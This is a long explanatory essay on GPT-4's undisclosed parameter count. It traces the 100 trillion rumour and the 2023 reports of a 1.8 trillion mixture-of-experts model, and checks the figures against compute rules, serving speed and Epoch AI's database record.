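# The parameter count of GPT-4 and the 1.8 trillion figure

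## What a parameter count is and what OpenAI has said about GPT-4's size

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. OpenAI released it in March 2023 and has never published its size, though it had published the sizes of its three numbered predecessors. The figure most people quote, about 1.8 trillion parameters, comes from outside reports in the summer of 2023. OpenAI itself has provided little information about the model's size. It has explicitly refused to disclose it, its chief executive Sam Altman has made some remarks, mostly about a different number, and one OpenAI measurement from November 2026 relates to size only indirectly.

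### Parameters, tokens and experts

A parameter is a number inside a neural network that training adjusts. Before training, the parameters are close to random and the model's predictions are worthless. Training changes the parameters in many small steps until the predictions improve. A token is the unit of text, often a word or part of one, that a language model reads and predicts. In a dense model, every parameter is used to process every token, so a single count gives both the model's total size and the number of parameters used per token.

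A mixture of experts needs two counts. Such a model contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Take an invented model with 2 billion parameters that every token passes through, plus eight experts of 1 billion parameters each, where the router picks two experts per token. The model stores 2 + 8 = 10 billion parameters, and these are its total parameters. Any single token meets only 2 + 2 = 4 billion of them, the active parameters. (Real models have a separate set of experts in each of many layers, and the router chooses afresh at each one, but the sums work the same way.)

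Total parameters determine how much memory the model needs. At two bytes per parameter, the invented model takes up 20 gigabytes. All the experts must stay in memory, even though most are unused for any given token, because the next token may need them. Active parameters determine how much arithmetic each token requires. If an engineer gave the model 32 experts instead of eight and still used two per token, the total would rise to 34 billion while the active count stayed at 4 billion. A headline could accurately call the new model "more than three times the size", although it would not take noticeably more arithmetic to run.

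### The rule for training compute

Computer scientists count computation in FLOP, single floating-point operations such as one addition or one multiplication. Training compute is the number of FLOP spent on training a model, and a simple rule approximates it:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the number of FLOP that training uses per active parameter for each token. When a token passes forward through the network, the computer multiplies each active parameter by an incoming value and adds the product to a running sum, which takes 2 FLOP. Training then compares the prediction with the actual next token and works backwards through the network to find how to change the parameters. This backward pass takes another 4 FLOP per parameter because it needs two multiply-and-add steps. One calculates how the error depends on the parameter, so that training can adjust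 it. The other calculates how the error depends on the incoming value, so that the layer before can make the same calculation. The rule leaves out some of the work of comparing tokens with one another, which grows with text length but is usually a small correction for large models.

GPT-3 is a good test of the rule. It has 175 billion parameters, all active, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens. The rule gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, and OpenAI published a figure of 3.14 × 10²³.

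Training the invented model on 100 billion tokens would take 6 × 4 billion × 100 billion, or 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. The version with 32 experts would need the same amount, so the training compute alone does not determine the total parameter count. Calculating the active parameter count from it also requires the number of training tokens, since 8 billion active parameters and 50 billion tokens give the same product.

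### The sizes OpenAI published, and the one it withheld

OpenAI reported 117 million parameters for GPT-1 (2018), 1.5 billion for GPT-2 (2019) and 175 billion for GPT-3 (2020). All three are dense models. GPT-2 was about 13 times the size of GPT-1, and GPT-3 was about 117 times the size of GPT-2, so a reader in 2021 could have expected the next model to have many trillions of parameters by extrapolating from this growth.

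OpenAI had published parameter counts for earlier GPT models but did not publish one for GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says it gives "no further details about the architecture (including model size), hardware, training compute", dataset construction or training method. It cites "the competitive landscape" and "the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4" as the reasons. OpenAI also said it planned to share more technical detail with outside parties who could advise it on weighing those two considerations against the scientific value of openness.

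OpenAI describes GPT-4 only in general terms, as a "Transformer-style" model (the Transformer is the standard design for language models) trained on public and licensed data and then tuned using human feedback. That description fits a dense model and a mixture of experts equally well.

The closest the report comes to disclosing GPT-4's size is two charts about compute, which OpenAI included to show that it could forecast a large model's performance from small ones. For the first, OpenAI trained small models in the same way as GPT-4, with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. It measured their loss, a score for prediction error, on code from its internal codebase that was not in the training data. It then fitted the curve L(C) = aCᵇ + c, where L is the loss, C is the training compute and c is the loss that would remain however much compute was used. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's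 final loss. The second chart shows a similar prediction for a set of programming problems, based on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Both charts give compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. A FLOP count for one of the small models would have been enough to calculate the others, but OpenAI published none. Even that would have revealed only GPT-4's training compute, which isn't enough to determine its total parameter count.

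### The 100 trillion rumour

A parameter count for GPT-4 had been circulating for a year and a half when the technical report appeared, and it seems to have started with one remark. In August 2021 Cerebras, a startup that makes very large computer chips, announced that a cluster of its machines could support models of up to 120 trillion parameters, as reported in VentureBeat's *Cerebras CS-2 brain-scale chip can power AI models with 120 trillion parameters* (2021). Its chief executive, Andrew Feldman, told Wired, "From talking to OpenAI, GPT-4 will be about 100 trillion parameters," and added that it would not be ready for several years (Will Knight, *A New Chip Cluster Will Make Massive AI Models Possible*, 2021).

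This evidence seems weak because Feldman was passing on a conversation about a model that nobody had yet built, and he was selling hardware for models of almost exactly that size. He told Knight that Cerebras had tested its system only with "synthetic parameters" because no real model was that big. At two bytes each, 100 trillion parameters would take up 200 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of 2,500 of the 80-gigabyte chips then on the market. Cerebras was also advertising "brain-scale" AI, and Tom's Hardware's *World's Largest Chip Unlocks Brain-Sized AI Models With Cerebras CS-2* put the number of synapses in a human brain at 100 trillion. That comparison may have influenced what Feldman said or what he heard, but this is a guess.

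The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4*, a newsletter essay, names Knight's article as the first public source for the 100 trillion figure and the writer's own September 2021 article as the second. That second article, headlined "GPT-4 Will Have 100 Trillion Parameters—500x the Size of GPT-3", drew about 100,000 views. The writer admits that it dropped hedges. The headline left out Feldman's "about", and "several years" became "a few years".

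Altman contradicted the number almost at once, but in remarks that nobody could check. In September 2021 he took questions at an online meetup of about 250 people, most of them from the forum LessWrong. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI*, he said that GPT-4 probably would not be much larger than GPT-3 but would use significantly more computing power, with the gains coming mainly from better data, better algorithms and finer tuning. He also said that a model with 100 trillion parameters was a long way off and that OpenAI was not aiming for that with GPT-4. The plan was at least coherent, because by the rule above, a model with few extra parameters can use much more compute if it is trained on many more tokens.

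Altman's reported remark is uncertain evidence of GPT-4's size. The Decoder relied on one attendee's written summary, which was taken down at Altman's request, and no recording exists. The summary also says Altman described GPT-4 as a text-only model, but the GPT-4 that OpenAI released also accepts images. Either the notes were wrong or the plan changed in the following eighteen months, in which case the planned size could have changed too. The later figure of 1.8 trillion would make GPT-4 about ten times as large as GPT-3 in total parameters, which is hard to reconcile with "not much larger".

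The newsletter writer published a correction in April 2022, but after ChatGPT came out that November, the 100 trillion figure spread faster than ever, now as a picture of a tiny GPT-3 beside an enormous GPT-4. Two versions of the picture got a total of 5 million views on Twitter. In a widely shared tweet from 11 January 2023, one user listed 175 billion parameters for GPT-3 and 100 trillion for GPT-4, and promised "something absolutely mindblowing". The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO dampens expectations for GPT-4 and AI text detectors* reproduces the tweet and a parody of the picture that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, posted nine days later.

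An interviewer from StrictlyVC, a venture capital newsletter, asked Altman about the chart that same month. Futurism reported that he called the claim "complete bullshit" and the rumour mill "a ridiculous thing". Some of the coverage misstated the claim he was denying. The Hindu described the chart as a comparison of how much data the two models had trained on, and the key points above The Decoder's article give the rumoured figure as 10 trillion.

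Altman denied one number in that interview and gave no other. His answer is compatible with GPT-4 being the size of GPT-3, having 1.8 trillion parameters, or having several times that many. It is therefore not evidence against the 1.8 trillion figure, which nobody had published when he spoke.

In April 2023, a month after GPT-4's release, Altman went further and played down size as a measure. Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over*, quotes him telling an audience at MIT that "we're at the end of the era" of giant models. He argued that developers should pursue capability rather than parameter count, and should welcome fewer parameters, or several smaller models working together, if these gave better results. In hindsight, the mention of several smaller models sounds like a hint at a mixture of experts, but in Meyer's account Altman was talking about where the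 field might go and did not refer to how GPT-4 works.

There was good evidence by then that he was right about parameter counts. In 2022 DeepMind compared two of its own dense models, Gopher and Chinchilla. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Their training compute was similar, at about 5.0 × 10²³ and 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP by the rule, but Chinchilla performed better with a quarter of the parameters.

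### What OpenAI disclosed in 2026

OpenAI published no further measurement of this kind for GPT-4 until 22 November 2026, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), a record of how well the company's models predict text. Pachocki argued that AI developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. The post covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all scored on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR. GPT-4's log-perplexity is about 0.91 and GPT-3.5's is about 0.99. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) repeats these figures.

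Log-perplexity is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the correct next token, averaged over all the tokens in a text, so a lower score is better. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example "I really like chocolate", in which the model is given the first three words and the score depends on the probability it gave to the fourth. GPT-4's score of 0.91 means that it typically gave the correct next token about a 40% chance, compared with 37% for GPT-3.5.

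OpenAI's chart arranges the models by date and has no axis for compute. Raschka wrote that he would "still love to see the same plot with training FLOPs". Neither his account nor the list of figures on overfeed.news includes a parameter count or a compute figure for GPT-4.

A score of 0.91 is compatible with a wide range of model sizes, because loss depends on the amount and quality of the training text as well as on the number of parameters. A smaller model trained on more data can match a larger one trained on less. The curve from 2023 links loss to compute, but OpenAI never published its constants, and it measured loss in bits per word, whereas the new figures are per token. The 2026 scores also suggest that loss is only loosely linked to any one property of a model. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2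 score about the same although they are almost three years apart. He also cautions that the held-out sample is small, as OpenAI concedes, and that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, after GPT-4. The change doesn't affect the comparison with GPT-3.5, which uses the same tokenizer as GPT-4, but it could distort comparisons with later models.

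## The 2023 reports of 1.8 trillion parameters and the evidence for them

On 24 March 2023, ten days after GPT-4's release, the news site Semafor published *The secret history of Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and OpenAI*, an account of how the two men fell out over the company. It included the sentence "The latest language model, GPT-4, has 1 trillion parameters." The reporter spoke to eight unnamed people "familiar with the inside story", but the article is nearly all about money and control of OpenAI. Many of its other claims are attributed to "people familiar with the matter", while the parameter count has no such attribution. The figure may have come from an engineer who knew the model, an executive who rounded heavily, or gossip. The article does not mention experts or active parameters. Its main value as evidence is its early date, which means the reporter cannot have copied the number from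 the reports that followed.

### Eight sets of 220 billion

Three months later, George Hotz described both the size and the structure of GPT-4 in the June 2023 Latent Space podcast episode *Commoditizing the Petaflop*. Hotz, the first person to unlock the iPhone, was then starting tiny corp, a company that makes computers for running AI models locally. He said he knew "some rough numbers on the weights" of GPT-4. When a host suggested a trillion parameters, Hotz answered that the model had "220 billion in each head" and was an eight-way mixture. He said OpenAI had trained the same model eight times and added a trick that involved 16 inferences. He named no source. In their notes, the hosts ask listeners not to obsess over this part of the conversation "as it is mostly rumor".

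Hotz was arguing that GPT-4 was only "a little bigger than GPT-3" and that companies are secretive when they have something unimpressive to hide. Other people, not Hotz, multiplied 220 billion by eight to get 1.76 trillion. That figure was in the news by 28 June, in an article from The Decoder now titled *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023).

A different account appeared the next day in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for George Hotz*, where Hotz says GPT-4 has 220 billion parameters and calls it "a 16 way mixture model with eight sets of weights". When Fridman jokingly asked how he had found this out, Hotz replied that everyone at OpenAI knew it was true, which does not identify his source.

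Both versions have eight sets of weights, but 16 is the number of inferences in the first and the number of ways in the mixture in the second. Hotz seems to have heard this detail without fully understanding it. If the model literally made 16 passes through a 220-billion-parameter network, it would use 3.52 trillion parameters per token, twice as many as a dense model with 1.76 trillion. That would defeat the purpose of a mixture of experts, which engineers use to reduce computation.

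On 20 June Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building neural networks, lent Hotz some support by tweeting that he "might have heard the same" and that "no one wants to say it out loud". His tweet, which The Decoder reproduces, lists eight experts of 220 billion parameters each and "16-iter inference". The rumour was therefore probably circulating among well-placed people before Hotz repeated it in public. But Chintala's version includes the same unusual figure of 16, which suggests that both men had heard the same story. The tweet doesn't show that either had independent knowledge of the model.

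### The SemiAnalysis report

The 1.8 trillion figure gets most of its authority from SemiAnalysis, a newsletter about chips and the AI industry. In *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, published on 10 July 2023, Patel and Wong (2023) wrote that they had gathered information on GPT-4 "from many sources", including its parameter count and number of layers. They did not identify the sources or say whether any worked at OpenAI. In the free part of the article, they describe GPT-4 only as having more than 1 trillion parameters. The paywall begins directly under the heading "Model Architecture".

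Most people therefore know the details from a Twitter thread by Yam Peleg, which is no longer online. Thompson (2023), who tracks language models on the site LifeArchitect, kept the text. The thread gives these numbers:

- about 1.8 trillion parameters in total, across 120 layers
- 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, two of which process any given token
- about 55 billion shared parameters for attention, the part of the network that compares tokens with one another
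- about 280 billion active parameters

The thread labels the mixture of experts "Confirmed" but introduces the total parameter count with "We believe". That total covers only the text model, and a separate component for images adds more parameters.

The thread is an imperfect copy of the paid article. Peleg added material of his own, such as a guess that OpenAI had collected college textbooks by hand, and a reader can't always tell his additions from Patel and Wong's reporting. The description of the serving hardware also splits the model into 16 stages in one line and 15 in another.

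SemiAnalysis almost certainly did not learn of GPT-4's sparse design from Hotz. Patel and Wong say that an article SemiAnalysis published on 24 January 2023, five months before Hotz spoke, revealed OpenAI's approach "at a high-level". The article discussed the limits of dense models and how GPT-4 would get past them. There is no similar record of when Patel and Wong learned the parameter count, so their total could be a separate finding or a more careful version of the rumour that Hotz and Chintala had heard.

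People who compiled the reports also mixed them together, which can make one claim look like several. Thompson's summary table lists GPT-4 at 1.76 trillion parameters, the product of Hotz's numbers, but its footnote cites Semafor's article, which gives one trillion. The table also lists GPT-4 as about 5.7 times the size of GPT-3, which fits one trillion, whereas 1.76 trillion would be about ten times GPT-3's 175 billion.

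### Checking the parts

Hotz's numbers multiply out to 8 × 220 = 1,760 billion parameters. The numbers in the leaked thread add up as follows:

total = 16 × 111 + 55 = 1,831 billion

active = 2 × 111 + 55 = 277 billion

The thread rounds these to 1.8 trillion and 280 billion, so its parts are consistent with its totals. The Decoder wrote that the leak confirmed most of what Hotz and others had said. The leak does support a mixture of experts with a total near 1.8 trillion parameters, and the two totals differ by only 4%, but they are for different architectures. One has eight experts, and the other has 16 that are half the size.

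They also differ in what the experts share. Hotz described eight whole models, and multiplying by eight counts every part of each model separately. In a typical mixture of experts, all tokens pass through the same attention parameters, which the model stores only once. The name of Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, suggests 56 billion parameters, but it has about 47 billion because its experts share the rest of the network. If Hotz's eight models shared 55 billion parameters, each would have 165 billion of its own, and the total would be 8 × 165 + 55 = 1,375 billion.

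| Version (billions of parameters) | Experts | Per expert | Shared | Total | Active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotz, nothing shared | 8 | 220 | 0 | 1,760 | 220 with one expert per token, 440 with two |
| Hotz, 55 billion shared | 8 | 165 | 55 | 1,375 | 220 with one expert per token, 385 with two |
| Leaked thread | 16 | 111 | 55 | 1,831 | 277 |

So the totals agree only if Hotz's models share nothing, which is an unusual design. The match may have a simpler explanation. Two experts of 111 billion make 222 billion, and 16 experts make eight such pairs. Someone who knew that each token used about 220 billion expert parameters, an eighth of the whole, could easily have passed this on as "eight models of 220 billion". That would also explain why Hotz repeatedly mentioned the number 16 without giving it a fixed meaning. This is a guess, but if it is right, Hotz and SemiAnalysis were reporting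 the same information, and their agreement adds little evidence beyond what either report provides alone.

The thread also contains an error that many people have copied. It gives the arithmetic for one token as "~560 TFLOPs", where a TFLOP is a trillion FLOP. A forward pass takes 2 FLOP per active parameter, so the correct figure is 2 × 280 billion = 560 billion FLOP, or 0.56 TFLOP. The thread's figure for a dense model of the same total size, "~3,700 TFLOP", is also a thousand times too high and should be about 3.7 TFLOP. Because both figures are off by the same factor, the error doesn't affect the ratio between them. On these numbers, GPT-4 does about 15% of the arithmetic of a dense model of its size, and only about 1.6 times as much as GPT-3, which has a tenth of the parameters.

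Invented figures could add up just as well, so this arithmetic is not evidence that the numbers are true. It does separate the thread's three claims, which are a total parameter count, an active parameter count and a design. Outside evidence for one of them may not support the others.

### The argument from speed

In the free part of the SemiAnalysis article, Patel and Wong make an argument from reading speed that anyone can check. People read about 250 words per minute on average, and the fastest read about 1,000. A chatbot must therefore produce at least 8.33 tokens per second to keep up with an average reader and 33.33 to keep up with the fastest. Both figures assume two tokens per word, which is on the high side for English. For each token, the chips must read from memory every parameter used to produce it, so memory speed limits how fast a large model can answer, however quickly the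 chips can multiply.

For a dense model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, the chips have to read 2 terabytes per token. A server with eight H100s, Nvidia's newest data-centre chips at the time, can read roughly 27 terabytes per second, which allows at most 13 tokens per second. Patel and Wong assume that other overheads take as much memory traffic as the parameters do, which halves the speed. Storing each parameter in one byte would double it, but it would still be well short of 33.33 tokens per second. They put the practical limit for such a server at around 300 billion parameters. Yet OpenAI was serving GPT-4 at reading speed on A100s, an older and slower chip, for $0.06 per 1,000 tokens. They conclude that the model must be sparse, meaning that each token uses only some of its parameters.

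The conclusion follows only if GPT-4 has more than a trillion parameters, and that premise comes from their unnamed sources. A dense model with 200 billion parameters would also have been fast enough. GPT-4's speed constrains the number of parameters read per token. The reported 277 billion active parameters are consistent with that speed, because eight A100s can read about 16 terabytes per second, enough for 29 tokens per second, or about 15 with the same allowance for overheads. This calculation would give the same result whether the idle experts added 100 billion parameters or 10 trillion.

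The argument is also weaker for a busy service than for a single user. A server normally answers many people at once, and their tokens go to different experts. If 32 users' tokens each go to two of 16 experts at random, the chance that a given expert goes unused at a given layer is (14/16)³², or about 1.4%. The server then has to read almost the whole model at every step, even if the model is sparse. OpenAI could avoid this by spreading the experts over more chips, and according to the thread it served GPT-4 on clusters of 128 chips. But it could also have spread a dense model over more chips, at a higher cost. The speed argument makes sparsity likely for a model above a trillion parameters, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 was that large.

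The memory needed to hold a model depends on its total parameter count. At two bytes each, 1,831 billion parameters fill 46 chips of 80 gigabytes. A remark from OpenAI may conflict with that total. Thompson's log for 10 June 2023 quotes OpenAI's chief executive or president (it doesn't specify which) as saying that the company had compressed a model "down to basically end up running on one machine". If the machine was a standard server with eight such chips, a model of 1,831 billion parameters would fit only at under 3 bits per parameter, instead of the usual 16. However, the words "this research model" are in square brackets in the log, so somebody added them to explain what the speaker was referring to, and it may not have been GPT-4.

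### Nvidia's 1.8 trillion parameter model

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, became a more prominent source for the number on 18 March 2024, when he gave the keynote at the company's annual conference. His slides included a model labelled "GPT-MoE-1.8T" (MoE stands for mixture of experts). According to Chiang's transcript in *Think in Context*, Huang said that OpenAI's latest state-of-the-art model had "approximately 1.8 trillion parameters". He did not name GPT-4, but AIwire's *The Generative AI Future Is Now, Nvidia’s Huang Says* (2024) reported the remark as being about GPT-4, which is the natural reading. Jim Fan, a research manager at Nvidia, made the same link in a post quoted in Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4* (2024), where he wrote "GPT-4-1.8T" and repeated the training time from Huang's talk.

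NVIDIA continued to cite GPT-MoE-1.8T, using it to promote a new system with 72 chips. NVIDIA's *Demystifying AI Inference Deployments for Trillion Parameter Large Language Models* uses a "GPT 1.8T MoE model with 16 experts" as its worked example. The number of experts matches SemiAnalysis's account but not Hotz's. The example doesn't name OpenAI or GPT-4.

Nvidia could have known the true figures, because it supplied the chips for GPT-4 and Huang had hand-delivered an early AI computer to OpenAI in 2016. But all of these numbers had been public for eight months, and a supplier that knew a customer's trade secret would have good reason not to put it on a slide. Huang's wording also sounds second-hand. In Chiang's transcript, he says that training such a model "apparently" took three to five months on 25,000 chips, the same chip count as in the leaked thread.

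Huang gave a similar figure in a later keynote at Computex, a trade show in Taipei, in June 2024. In Chiang's *Think in Context* transcript, Huang discusses the energy needed to train "a GPT 4, 2 trillion parameters, 8 trillion tokens". The Decoder's *Nvidia's Blackwell can train GPT-4 in 10 days* (2024), a report on the same event, gives 1.8 trillion parameters, so the 2 trillion is probably just rounding. The token count is harder to explain, because the leaked thread gives 13 trillion. If Nvidia had been working from OpenAI's real specifications, its figures would probably have been more consistent.

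Nvidia's use of the figure is still weak support for the total and the number of experts. Its engineers were in a position to hear if 1.8 trillion was badly wrong, and the company kept using it for its main sales comparisons. But Nvidia's use of the figure probably isn't independent of SemiAnalysis.

### The 400 billion estimate

A calculation from scaling laws gives a much smaller model. DeepMind's researchers trained more than 400 smaller models to work out how best to divide a fixed amount of training compute between parameters and tokens, and then built Chinchilla to test the answer. Their result is often simplified to 20 tokens per parameter. With N parameters and 20N tokens, the rule for training compute becomes

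C ≈ 6 × N × 20N = 120N²

The leaked thread puts GPT-4's training compute at 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At about 20 training tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with about 420 billion parameters on 8.5 trillion tokens. People used a similar estimate, with a central value of 400 billion and a range from 100 billion to 1 trillion, to argue that GPT-4 probably had fewer than a trillion parameters. DeepMind researchers had also written that a trillion-parameter model was unlikely to be the best choice for a budget below 10²⁶ FLOP.

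The reasoning holds for dense models like DeepMind's. In a mixture of experts, N in the compute rule is the number of active parameters, so 420 billion should be compared with 277 billion, which removes the apparent conflict with 1.8 trillion. The active count is about a third lower than 420 billion, but OpenAI had a good reason to choose fewer active parameters and more tokens, since training costs the same either way and the smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards. Patel and Wong recommend this for any model a company plans to deploy.

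The thread also contains the opposite complaint, that OpenAI should have used twice as many tokens to meet DeepMind's standard. That standard is 5.5 trillion tokens if only active parameters are counted, less than half the reported 13 trillion, and about 37 trillion if all parameters are counted. Neither calculation is quite right, because experts that are idle for one token still add to what the model can learn, though by less than the same number of active parameters would.

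The estimate of 400 billion is therefore not evidence for or against a total of 1.8 trillion. If GPT-4 had eight experts instead of 16, each with 111 billion parameters, and still used two per token, its total would be 943 billion, close to the figure in Semafor's article, but its active parameter count and training compute would be unchanged.

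## How Epoch AI records GPT-4

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, runs a public database where people can look up an AI model's size and the amount of computation used to train it. In 2025, its GPT-4 record had an estimate of training compute but no parameter count. The estimate is based on second-hand reports, and Epoch gave the record the lowest of its three confidence labels.

Epoch AI's database covers 3,731 models, according to *Records*, a guide to its fields. It has a parameter count for 64% of them and a training compute figure for 38%. Anyone can download the data for free. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide* lists The Economist and the website Our World in Data among the database's users, and Stanford University's annual AI Index has published cost estimates based on the data. Governments have a reason to care about the compute figures because the EU's AI Act and a US executive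 order both tied reporting requirements to training compute (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024, *Tracking large-scale AI models*).

### The GPT-4 record

Epoch's public table *Compute-intensive models* includes the full record for GPT-4:

| Field | Entry | Epoch's note |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | blank | none |
| Training compute | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | "a rough estimate", with a 90% interval of 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵ |
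| Dataset size | 4.9 trillion words | based on second-hand reports, "not verified by OpenAI" |
| Training hardware | 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips (40-gigabyte version) | none |
| Confidence | Speculative | none |

Epoch derived its dataset figure from the July 2023 SemiAnalysis report, which it names in its note. That report put the training run at 13 trillion tokens. Epoch assumed 0.75 words per token and that OpenAI had trained on the text twice, so it calculated 13 × 0.75 / 2 ≈ 4.9 trillion words.

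Epoch gave no reason for leaving the parameter field blank. It accepted a weak source for at least one other model in the same table, ByteDance's Doubao-pro, which it lists at 500 billion parameters with the note "[Speculative]" and a link to a web post. Epoch also took GPT-4's token count from a SemiAnalysis report but not the parameter count in the same report. Perhaps its staff trusted the parameter count less, or perhaps nobody got round to entering it. They evidently had some view of GPT-4's design, because their note on GPT-4 Turbo, a later version, reads "Not known. Maybe smaller/sparser than GPT-4".

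The table has no column for training time, but the database includes an estimate. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025), an Epoch article that uses this estimate, gives it as 90 to 100 days.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes two main ways to estimate training compute when a developer doesn't publish it. One is to count the operations, using the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. For a mixture of experts, Epoch counts only the active experts.

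The other is to work from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Epoch says utilisation is typically 30% to 50% in large training runs. Its worked example is ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI trained for roughly 2,500 chip-days on V100s, an older Nvidia chip with a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP per second. A chip-day is one chip running for one day, or 86,400 seconds. Epoch assumes 30% utilisation, so its estimate is 2,500 × 86,400 × 125 trillion × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

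Epoch prefers counting when it has enough information, because the hardware method usually involves a guess about utilisation. But it used the hardware method for GPT-4. Counting would have required an active parameter count, which the record doesn't include. OpenAI has published none of the inputs for either method, and Epoch says it used second-hand reports to estimate roughly which chips OpenAI used and for how long.

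### Both calculations for GPT-4

The leaked summary of the SemiAnalysis report contains enough numbers to try both methods. Counting uses its 277 billion active parameters and 13 trillion tokens:

6 × 277 billion × 13 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

For the hardware method, *GPT-4 Tokens*, an online copy of the leaked summary, gives about 25,000 A100s running for 90 to 100 days at 32% to 36% utilisation. An A100's peak speed is 312 trillion FLOP per second. With the middle of each range, and 95 days written as 8.2 million seconds, the result is:

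25,000 × 312 trillion × 8.2 million × 0.34 ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Both results are close to Epoch's 2.1 × 10²⁵. The low ends of the two ranges give 1.9 × 10²⁵ and the high ends give 2.4 × 10²⁵, well inside Epoch's 90% interval. (The counting calculation covers only the text training. The leaked summary also mentions about 2 trillion further tokens for training on images, which would add roughly 15% if each of them used as many parameters.)

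The agreement between the two methods is weak evidence because all the inputs come from one report, and the utilisation figure was probably derived from the others. Engineers normally calculate utilisation by dividing the number of operations in a training run by the number the chips could have done at peak speed. The leaked summary rounds the active parameters to 280 billion, which makes the count 2.18 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Dividing this by the peak output of 25,000 A100s gives 36% over 90 days and 32% over 100 days, which are the two ends of the reported range. So someone at OpenAI or SemiAnalysis seems to have worked out the utilisation from the parameter and token counts. If so, the hardware calculation just reverses that step, and the two methods would have agreed even if the parameter count was wrong.

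The reported figures imply a realistic utilisation, near the bottom of Epoch's typical range. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gives a utilisation of 48% for BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters that was also trained on A100s. If the reported numbers of chips, days and tokens are right, a utilisation of 30% to 50% corresponds to about 250 billion to 410 billion active parameters. This check covers only active parameters, so it doesn't show how many inactive ones the model had.

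It would, however, catch an easy mistake, which is to put GPT-4's total parameter count into the rule:

6 × 1.8 trillion × 13 trillion ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This figure is about 6.5 times too high, and nearly three times Epoch's estimate for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a Google model released nine months after GPT-4. The reported hardware could not have done that much computation, because even at peak speed for 100 days, 25,000 A100s would perform only 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than half of it.

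### When training ended

Cottier and colleagues, citing OpenAI's technical report, say that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, seven months before its release. If training took 90 to 100 days, it started between late April and early June of that year.

The training date supports the report that GPT-4 was trained on A100s. Cottier and colleagues date the release of the A100's successor, the H100, to 21 September 2022, after GPT-4's training had ended. The A100 had been on sale since 2020 and was the obvious choice for a large run in the summer of 2022. Without the training date, an analyst could easily have guessed the wrong chip. When Cottier and colleagues don't know when a model was trained, they assume that training ended 60 days before publication. For GPT-4, that would have been January 2023, when the H100 was already out.

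But the date is no help with the number of chips or the length of the run, since OpenAI hasn't said when training started.

### What the Speculative label covers

Epoch AI labels its estimates Confident, Likely or Speculative. It thinks the true value has a 90% chance of being within a factor of 3 of a Confident estimate, a factor of 10 of a Likely one, and a factor of 31 of a Speculative one. Its documentation uses GPT-4 as the example of a Speculative estimate, one that depends almost entirely on credible ranges for details the developer never reported.

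Taken literally, the label means GPT-4's training compute could be anywhere from 6.8 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The bottom of that range is about twice the compute OpenAI used for GPT-3. The top is higher than Epoch's estimate for Grok-3, which xAI released two years after GPT-4 and trained on a cluster of 100,000 H100s. The interval in the GPT-4 record is much narrower, from about 2.6 times lower than the estimate to 2.1 times higher, and would fit the Confident label.

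Most likely, the label grades the type of evidence, while the interval shows how much the compute estimate could vary if the second-hand reports are roughly right. The interval seems the better guide to GPT-4's compute for anyone who accepts those reports, but they could be wrong, as the label indicates.

Epoch's confidence label applies to the most uncertain of three fields (training compute, parameters and dataset size), ignoring any that Epoch has left blank. The parameter field for GPT-4 was blank, so "Speculative" described only the compute and dataset figures. The record is therefore not evidence that Epoch endorsed 1.8 trillion parameters within a factor of 30, or that Epoch doubted the figure.

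Epoch AI has not graded GPT-4 consistently either. Its list of models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP labels the same estimate "Low-precision" and uses "Speculative" mostly for models with no numerical estimate. *Notable AI models*, from Our World in Data, reproduced a description of the labels in late 2026 under which an estimate can count as "Likely" if it is based on "a detailed leak" or on what an engineer says on a podcast. The evidence for GPT-4 closely fits that description, so its estimate would seem to move up a grade there too.

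### The same figures without the caveats

People who reuse the numbers in Epoch's record tend to leave out its warnings. Lee writes of "the 90 to 100 days it took to train the original GPT-4" without mentioning that the duration comes from unnamed sources. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025), an article based on Epoch's data, says that GPT-4 "was trained on almost 13 trillion tokens", and that this was over 2,000 times the text of the English Wikipedia. Epoch's record describes the token count as unverified and halves it to allow for repeated text, which would reduce the multiple to about 1,060.

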